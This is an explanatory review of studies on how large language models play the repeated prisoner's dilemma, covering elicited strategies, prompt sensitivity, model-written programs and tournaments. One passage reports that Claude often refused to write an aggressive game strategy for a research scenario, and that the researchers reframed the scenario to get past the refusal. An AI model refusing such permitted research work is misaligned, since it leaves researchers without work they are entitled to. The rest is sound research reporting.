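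These four rules all cooperate after mutual cooperation and defect after the opponent exploits them. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, any strategy that does both (pCC = 1 and pCD = 0) meets both partner conditions at w = 0, whatever its pDC and pDD. Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave these two answers in every baseline call, so their other answers, which differ widely, did not affect their label. Only Llama's other answers could affect its label, because it sometimes cooperated with an agent that had just exploited it.

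The agreement between the models is still informative. If five models had each picked a deterministic rule by coin toss, all five would have been partners only about once in a thousand times. But the models probably learned from much of the same text, so they aren't five independent cases. The payoffs in the prompt are also the best known in the literature, so a model could have recognised the game despite the neutral labels.

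The partner label is more informative in conditions where it also restricts pDD. At w = 0.01, or at w = 0 with x between 6 and 9, only two of the 16 rules, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, are partners. In the baseline experiment, two of the five models qualified as partners at w = 0.01. In the payoff experiments with x above 5, GPT-4o's strategy was a partner at x = 6, 7 and 8, and GPT-5's was at x = 6. The other three models never produced a partner strategy in those experiments.

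## Whether a model's class survives new instructions and actual play

Calling a model a partner assumes that its answers stay much the same when its instructions change, and that it would play the way it answers. Pal and colleagues tested the first assumption by adding single sentences to their prompt. They tested the second, much less thoroughly, by letting the models play each other. Other researchers have observed models in longer games or asked them to write whole strategies.

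### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues tried nine sentences in the prompt. Four encourage competition, four encourage kindness, and "Play like a pro" has no clear direction. They kept the payoffs, the rest of the prompt and the 50 calls per situation the same. The table gives the class of each elicited strategy at w = 0, using "partner" in the weak sense. "Both" means the strategy is a friendly rival.

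| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | Partner | Partner | Both | Partner | Partner |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | Rival | Rival | Rival | Rival | Partner |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | Rival | Rival | Rival | Rival | Rival |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | Rival | Rival | Rival | Partner | Both |
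| "Think about winning." | Rival | Neither | Rival | Partner | Both |
| "Play like a pro." | Partner | Partner | Partner | Partner | Both |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | Partner | Neither | Neither | Partner | Partner |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | Partner | Neither | Neither | Neither | Partner |
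| "Be a saint." | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Partner |

All five baseline strategies are partners, but only 16 of the 45 strategies with an added sentence are. At w = 0.01, the number falls to six.

With the competitive sentences in the prompt, the models mostly played always defect. When told to get more points than the other agent, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defected in all 250 calls, and GPT-5 cooperated in only two. Llama cooperated in the opening round and after mutual cooperation, and defected in all but one of the other 150 calls. This is roughly grim trigger, so Llama still played a partner strategy despite the instruction to outscore the other agent.

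"Maximize your own number of points" is the most revealing of the four because it adds no new goal. The baseline prompt already explains that the reward is the total number of points. Claude cooperated in 200 of the 250 baseline calls but in none with this sentence added. Gemini and GPT-4o cooperated only after mutual cooperation, and in fewer than a third of those calls. Two copies of any of these three strategies would earn 1 point a round instead of about 3, so the change doesn't obviously serve the stated goal. GPT-5 and Llama kept cooperating with an agent that cooperated.

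The kind sentences removed the partner label for the opposite reason. Under all four of them, every model always cooperated after mutual defection. With pDD = 1, the partner condition at w = 0 becomes 1 ≤ 1 − pCD, so a partner can never cooperate right after an opponent exploits it. If it does, an unconditional defector earns

1 + 4/(2 − pCD)

points a round, which is more than 3 whenever pCD is above 0. Asked to think about fair outcomes, GPT-5 cooperated in one of the 50 calls in which the other agent had just exploited it. That single answer cost it the label, although a defector would earn only 3.02 points a round. Gemini cooperated in 48 of the 50 calls, and a defector would earn 4.85. "Be a saint" turned four models into always cooperate, against which a defector earns the full 5 points. All of these count as "neither", so the label hides large differences in how easily others can take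 advantage of a model.

At w = 0.01, a strategy with pDD = 1 cannot be a partner, so none of the 20 strategies elicited by the kind sentences qualifies. The six that do qualify all come from competitive sentences or "Play like a pro". Asking a model to be kind is thus a poor way to get a partner, because a partner must also punish defection.

"Play like a pro" shows that a model can stay in the same class while its behaviour changes. All five strategies remained partners at w = 0, but Claude's chance of cooperating after exploiting the other agent fell from 1 to 0.10, and Llama stopped forgiving altogether and became grim trigger.

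### Obedience or instability?

One might object that these changes show only obedience. A model that always defects when its prompt asks it to exploit the other agent is following instructions. Pal and colleagues also gave every model the system prompt "Follow specified goals", which may have strengthened this effect. (A system prompt is a standing instruction that accompanies the user's message.)

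The objection is convincing for "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" and "Be a saint", but not for "Maximize your own number of points", which repeats a goal the model already has. Even where obedience explains the change, the class describes the model together with its instructions, so someone who uses the model with other instructions can't rely on the baseline result.

A partner must cooperate fully with its own copy, but two instances of the same model may play different strategies if people give them different instructions. Suppose one person uses Claude with the baseline prompt, and another adds the sentence about getting more points. At w = 0, the first Claude plays Forgiver and averages 0.5 points a round, while the second always defects and averages 3. The limit on the opponent's payoff still holds because it applies to every opponent, but the two instances don't cooperate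 fully.

Earlier studies of actual play also found that instructions matter. According to the review by Pal and colleagues, *The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 in fifteen roles, such as a community organiser or a ruthless equities trader, with 30 variations of the prompt for each. Cooperation was highest for altruistic roles, followed by cooperative, neutral, selfish and competitive ones. *Understanding LLM agent behaviours via game theory* (Huynh and colleagues, 2025) compared English and Vietnamese prompts and found that the strategy a model's play most resembled depended strongly on the language.

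### Strategies that models write in advance

An instruction can also apply to a whole strategy. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies in ordinary language. GPT-4o then turned each description into a Python program that chooses a move from the history of the game. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs.

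Each combination of model, attitude and prompt style had 25 programs. The default prompt described the game directly. The "refine" prompt also asked the model to criticise and rewrite its strategy. The "prose" prompt began with a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, and avoided the language of game theory until the model had chosen a general approach.

The aggressive programs were less extreme than the answers Pal and colleagues obtained. GPT-4o defected in all 250 calls when asked to exploit the other agent, but its aggressive programs cooperated in 26% to 30% of rounds under the default prompt. Some of Claude's aggressive programs tried to restore cooperation after several rounds of mutual defection, a pattern that a model shown only the last round can't detect. The instructions also differed, so the difference in method may not explain the whole gap.

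The table gives average points per round for the program named first in each column.

| Model and prompt | Aggressive against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against aggressive | Cooperative against cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 1.81 | 2.09 | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o, refine | 2.20 | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.99 |
| GPT-4o, prose | 1.65 | 2.29 | 2.08 | 2.82 |
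| Claude, default | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 2.99 |
| Claude, refine | 1.87 | 2.18 | 2.10 | 2.86 |
| Claude, prose | 1.64 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.64 |

In every row, the aggressive programs finish at least slightly ahead of the cooperative ones, but they earn less against a cooperative program than another cooperative program would. On average, then, the cooperative programs behave like partners towards these opponents. This doesn't prove that any of them is a partner, since a different opponent might exploit them, and averages over 25 programs can hide weak ones.

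The prompt style changed which attitude did best against aggressive opponents. An aggressive program earned more than a cooperative one with the default prompt, but less with the other two.

Willis and colleagues simulated populations of twelve players to see which attitude would spread. At each step, they copied one player, chosen with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaced a randomly chosen player. They repeated this until only one attitude was left. When the three attitudes started with four players each, aggression took over in 14% of 100 runs for GPT-4o and 4% for Claude with the default prompt, compared with a third by chance. When eight of the twelve players started out aggressive, aggression took over in 66% of runs for GPT-4o and 36% for Claude, compared with 67% by chance.

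Mistakes reduced cooperation even between programs meant to cooperate. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, the average score for two of GPT-4o's cooperative programs playing each other fell from 3.00 to 2.62 points a round with the default prompt. For Claude's, it fell from 2.99 to 2.07, below the 2.25 that two copies of tit-for-tat would average under the same conditions.

In games without mistakes, neutral and cooperative programs behaved almost identically. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models either failed to distinguish the two attitudes or tended to cooperate by default, perhaps because of how companies train them. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy when the scenario involved academic researchers who could hide findings from a colleague, so Willis and colleagues moved the scenario to commercial engineering, which solved the problem.

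Elicited answers may change when a user rephrases a request, but a written program won't, and anyone can inspect it before use. The class then applies to that program, though the model may write a very different one next time.

### Tournaments between elicited strategies

Pal and colleagues also calculated how the elicited strategies would do in tournaments, without having the models play the matches. Each strategy's score is the sum of its average payoffs per round, either against all five strategies, including a copy of itself, or against only the other four.

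Under "Try to get more points than the other agent", Llama comes first with 6.88 points, while the other four models get about 5.12 each. Llama leads because of the match against its own copy, in which it scores 3 points. The next table shows how the scores under three competitive sentences change when matches between copies are excluded.

| Added sentence | Matches | Llama | GPT-5 | Claude | GPT-4o | Gemini |
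|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | With own copy | 6.88 | 5.12 | 5.12 | 5.12 | 5.12 |
| | Without own copy | 3.88 | 4.12 | 4.12 | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | With own copy | 8.97 | 7.69 | 6.78 | 6.78 | 6.78 |
| | Without own copy | 5.97 | 4.69 | 5.78 | 5.78 | 5.78 |
| "Think about winning." | With own copy | 9.10 | 8.21 | 6.31 | 6.31 | 6.14 |
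| | Without own copy | 6.10 | 5.21 | 5.31 | 5.31 | 5.03 |

Under the first sentence, Llama drops from first place to last because the other four strategies almost always defect. Under the other two sentences, Llama stays first because GPT-5 also cooperates, which gives it a second profitable match. A single partner strategy among defectors has to play against its own copy to succeed, but two different partner strategies can both gain by cooperating with each other.

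GPT-5 does worse than Llama because it forgives more. When told to "Maximize your own number of points", it cooperates after 76% of rounds of mutual defection. Each of the three defecting strategies earns 2.74 points a round against it, while GPT-5 earns 0.56. Against Llama, which plays grim trigger here, they each earn 1.04.

Pal and colleagues based their main ranking on the 15 experiments without a competitive or kind sentence. For each experiment, they ran one tournament in which models also played copies of themselves and one in which they didn't. They report that Claude won 12 of the 15 tournaments with copies and 11 of the 15 without, and finished in the top three in all 30. They conclude that Forgiver succeeds among language models.

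The main text's claim is stronger than the supplementary tables support, so at least one of them must be wrong. In the tables, Claude finishes first in only seven of the 15 tournaments where models also play copies of themselves, including two ties. It finishes fourth or fifth in four others (w = 0.5 and the payoff experiments with x at 6, 7 and 9).

Many of the margins are also tiny. In the baseline tournament, GPT-5 scores 14.9793 and Claude 14.9792. Over five games of 100 rounds each, the difference adds up to about a hundredth of a point. Every match that doesn't involve Gemini ends in full cooperation, so the ranking depends entirely on how each strategy fares with Gemini, which sometimes opens with defection. Claude and GPT-5 recover cooperation quickly after such an opening and do better than GPT-4o, which never forgives a defection.

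Forgiveness lowers a model's score more when Gemini defects more often. At x = 9, where mutual cooperation is worth 10 points and mutual defection 9, Gemini cooperates in the first round only 10% of the time and never forgives. In their matches, Gemini averages 13.62 points a round and Claude averages 5.03. Gemini wins this tournament and Claude finishes last.

### Ten rounds of actual play

For the actual games, Pal and colleagues had every model play every other model and a copy of itself, which gave 15 pairings. Each pair played two games, one with a prompt that gave the length as at least ten rounds and one with a prompt that gave it as exactly ten. Before each move, the models received the full history of the game.

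Every model cooperated in every round when the prompt gave no definite end. When the end was known, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the tenth round. Against the other models, it earned 32 points and they earned 27. Two of the other models playing each other earned 30 each, and two copies of GPT-5 earned 28 each.

Defecting in the last round earns more whatever the other player does, so the other four models gave up points for no strategic gain. This is particularly striking for Claude and GPT-4o, which never cooperated when the prompt described a single encounter. The tenth round of ten is strategically the same, since nothing follows it. But the models had to infer this from the game's length and the round number, whereas the single-encounter prompt explicitly ruled out further interaction. The nine preceding rounds of cooperation may also have influenced them.

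None of the models reasoned backwards from the end to defection in every round. GPT-5 took only the first step, which is to defect in the last round. No strategy can be a partner in this game, because an opponent who cooperates for nine rounds and then defects earns 32 points against a full cooperator, instead of the 30 it would earn by always cooperating. Whether a model can be a partner therefore depends on what it knows about the length of the game.

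The games also provide little evidence about whether the elicited strategies predict play. Before the last round, players faced only two of the five situations, the opening round and the round after mutual cooperation. In both, their moves were consistent with the elicited answers. Gemini had opened with cooperation in 82% of the baseline calls, and it cooperated on all six of its opening moves in each set of 15 games. If 82% were the true chance, this would happen in about 30% of such sets, so it is not surprising. But no player had to respond to a defection, so the games did not test the answers that distinguish Forgiver from grim trigger, or a partner from always cooperate.

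Akata and colleagues did observe such responses in the ten-round games they describe in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025). According to Pal and colleagues, GPT-4 cooperated at first but never again after a single defection, much like grim trigger. It did the same when the researchers renamed the moves or replaced points with dollars or coins. But when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 became willing to cooperate again after a defection.

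### Tournaments in which models remember the game

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, held seven tournaments in which language models made nearly 32,000 moves in total. Most tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies and two models. Over five phases, every player played every other, and strategies with higher average scores then gained copies at the expense of others.

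The prompt gave the usual payoffs, the chance that the game would end after each round, and up to 20 earlier moves. It set the goal of maximising total score and required a written explanation before each decision. No match lasted more than 30 rounds. The models were small or old even when the study appeared: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and, in one tournament, Claude 3 Haiku.

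The two more advanced models reacted very differently to the length of the game.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

With these payoffs, a memory-one strategy can be a partner only if w is at most 1/2. Cooperation can therefore be part of an equilibrium in the first two games but not in the third, and Gemini's near-total switch to defection matches this. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more in the shortest game. Unlike Gemini, it fits the pattern *Playing Against the Machine* describes, in which models cooperate often but hardly respond to the chance of another round.

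In the shortest game, Gemini grew from two players to 16, and the other eight played suspicious tit-for-tat. GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase. It still averaged 2.17 points a move, close to Gemini's 2.21, partly because more opponents cooperated in the first two phases.

The other survival results are weaker evidence. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of the main conditions only once. They also rounded the number of copies to whole players, so a strategy with two copies normally had to score about 12% above or 13% below the average to gain or lose one. With the advanced models and a 25% chance of ending, no strategy gained or lost a player in five phases. That may reflect the rounding as much as a real balance between the strategies.

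### Why observed responses are not an elicited strategy

Payne and Alloui-Cros also counted how often each model cooperated after each outcome of the previous round, and called the four rates a "strategic fingerprint". These rates resemble pCC, pCD, pDC and pDD, but as Pal and colleagues point out, the models had seen much more than the previous round, so the rates summarise behaviour over many different histories.

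A strategy's observed rate of cooperation after being exploited can depend on its opponent. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, defects only after two defections in a row. Against always defect, it cooperates after the first exploitation and defects after the second, so its rate is 50%. Against an opponent who alternates between cooperation and defection, it never faces two defections in a row, so its rate is 100%. If we took the 50% as a fixed pCD, we would expect it to punish half of the alternator's defections, but it punishes none.

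The models' written explanations suggest that they did use more than the last round. In one match against generous tit-for-tat, Gemini's explanation for defecting in the fourth round cited the opponent's two defections and one cooperation, and the chance that the game would end soon. A rule that uses only the last round could not count all three moves. Such explanations may not reveal what produced a decision, but Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the explanations did affect the models' choices.

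Observed rates also depend on which situations occur. If two cooperative players never exploit each other, their games don't show how they would respond to exploitation, which a test for partners must measure. Asking players what they would do in every situation provides this information.

The elicited strategy is limited because it describes a model that knows only the last round, while a model in a longer conversation usually knows more. Gemini and Llama no longer qualified as partners when Pal and colleagues showed them one additional round. Elicited answers are therefore better for checking whether a model meets the definition of a partner, while observed play is better for predicting what a model with a full history will do against similar opponents. To connect the two, researchers would have to give a model the same prompt and history in both settings and include opponents that exploit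 it.

### Version, prompt, horizon or opponent?

When two studies describe a model family differently, the studies themselves usually differ in several ways. Some comparisons within a single study come closer to isolating one cause.

| What changed | Comparison | Cooperation before | Cooperation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 with "Maximize your own number of points" added | 80% | 0% |
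| Horizon | Gemini 2.5 Flash as the chance of ending rises from 10% to 75% | 85% | 2% |
| Opponents | Gemini 2.5 Flash moves from mostly classic strategies to mostly other language models | 85% | 93% |
| Version | Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced by Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a 10% chance of ending | 63% | 85% |

The first row comes from isolated answers in five equally common situations, and the other three come from play. In the last row, both the version and the other language model in the tournament changed. Still, any of the four causes can produce a difference large enough to look like a change of character, and the prompt and the horizon can each reverse behaviour completely.

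The prompt alone could explain why Llama 3 was unforgiving in one study and Llama 3.3 was forgiving in another, even if Meta did not make the newer version kinder. In *Nicer than humans* (2025, first released in 2024), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents who cooperated at random. According to Pal and colleagues' summary of the results, Llama 3 behaved like grim trigger, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 failed to retaliate even against opponents who cooperated less than 30% of the time. Llama 3.3 was the most forgiving model in Pal and colleagues' own baseline experiment, but it switched to grim trigger when the prompt mentioned a stopping probability or asked for as many points as possible.

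For Claude, the prompt is a less obvious explanation. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving of their models and often restored cooperation even after an opponent had exploited it. In the baseline experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 never cooperated right after being exploited. It also didn't cooperate in any of the 200 calls in which it saw two rounds of history and the other agent had exploited it in the most recent one, so one extra round of history doesn't explain the difference. A much longer record of cooperation might explain it, because Claude 3 Haiku played mostly against models that cooperated in more than 90% of rounds, and a single defection looks less threatening in such a game. The change of model version is just as plausible, and neither study can separate the two explanations.

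The OpenAI results differ even more. GPT-4o never forgave a defection in the baseline experiment, but the cooperative and neutral programs it wrote for Willis and colleagues broadly followed tit-for-tat, which resumes cooperation when the opponent does. GPT-4o mini cooperated in most rounds of every tournament. The smaller model could be more forgiving, but GPT-4o's programs show that the way researchers ask for a strategy also affects how forgiving the strategy is.

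A similar problem arises with instructions to earn points. Payne and Alloui-Cros asked their models to maximise the total score, and both advanced models still cooperated in more than 85% of rounds when each round had a 10% chance of being the last. In the study by Pal and colleagues, a similar sentence made Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defect almost completely. These two models were larger and had to answer with a single letter. The models in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments explained their reasoning first, knew the chance of another round and could see how the opponent had behaved. Any of these differences might explain why they didn't defect in the same way.

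### Is a narrow label still useful?

Pal and colleagues propose their method as a standard tool for measuring progress as companies release new models. It can serve this purpose even if a model's label changes with the prompt or the game, because a difference between two versions given the same prompt and game is still informative. The test takes only 250 calls per model, and it covers situations that might never arise in a game between cooperative players.

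This is a good reason to repeat the questions, but a weaker reason to compare versions by their labels, because adding a sentence that doesn't change the goal of the game can reverse the ranking of two versions. At w = 0.01, GPT-4o's baseline strategy is a partner and GPT-5's is not, so the newer model seems to have lost a desirable property. With "Maximize your own number of points" added, GPT-5's strategy is a partner and GPT-4o's strategy always defects in practice.

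Testing models on a fixed set of prompts would reveal such reversals. Across the baseline prompt and the nine added sentences, Llama's strategy is a partner in eight of the ten cases at w = 0 and in five at w = 0.01. The counts are five and two for GPT-5, four and none for Claude, two and one for GPT-4o, and two and none for Gemini. These totals depend on the choice of sentences, since a set with more kind sentences would produce fewer partners at w = 0.01.

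A comparison of versions would therefore be more informative if it reported, for each prompt, the five cooperation probabilities, the most an opponent could earn, and what the model would earn in that match. These figures would distinguish GPT-5's single forgiving answer under "Think about fair outcomes" from Gemini's 48 forgiving answers, although the label is the same for both. They would also show changes that don't affect the label, such as Llama's switch from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger under "Play like a pro".
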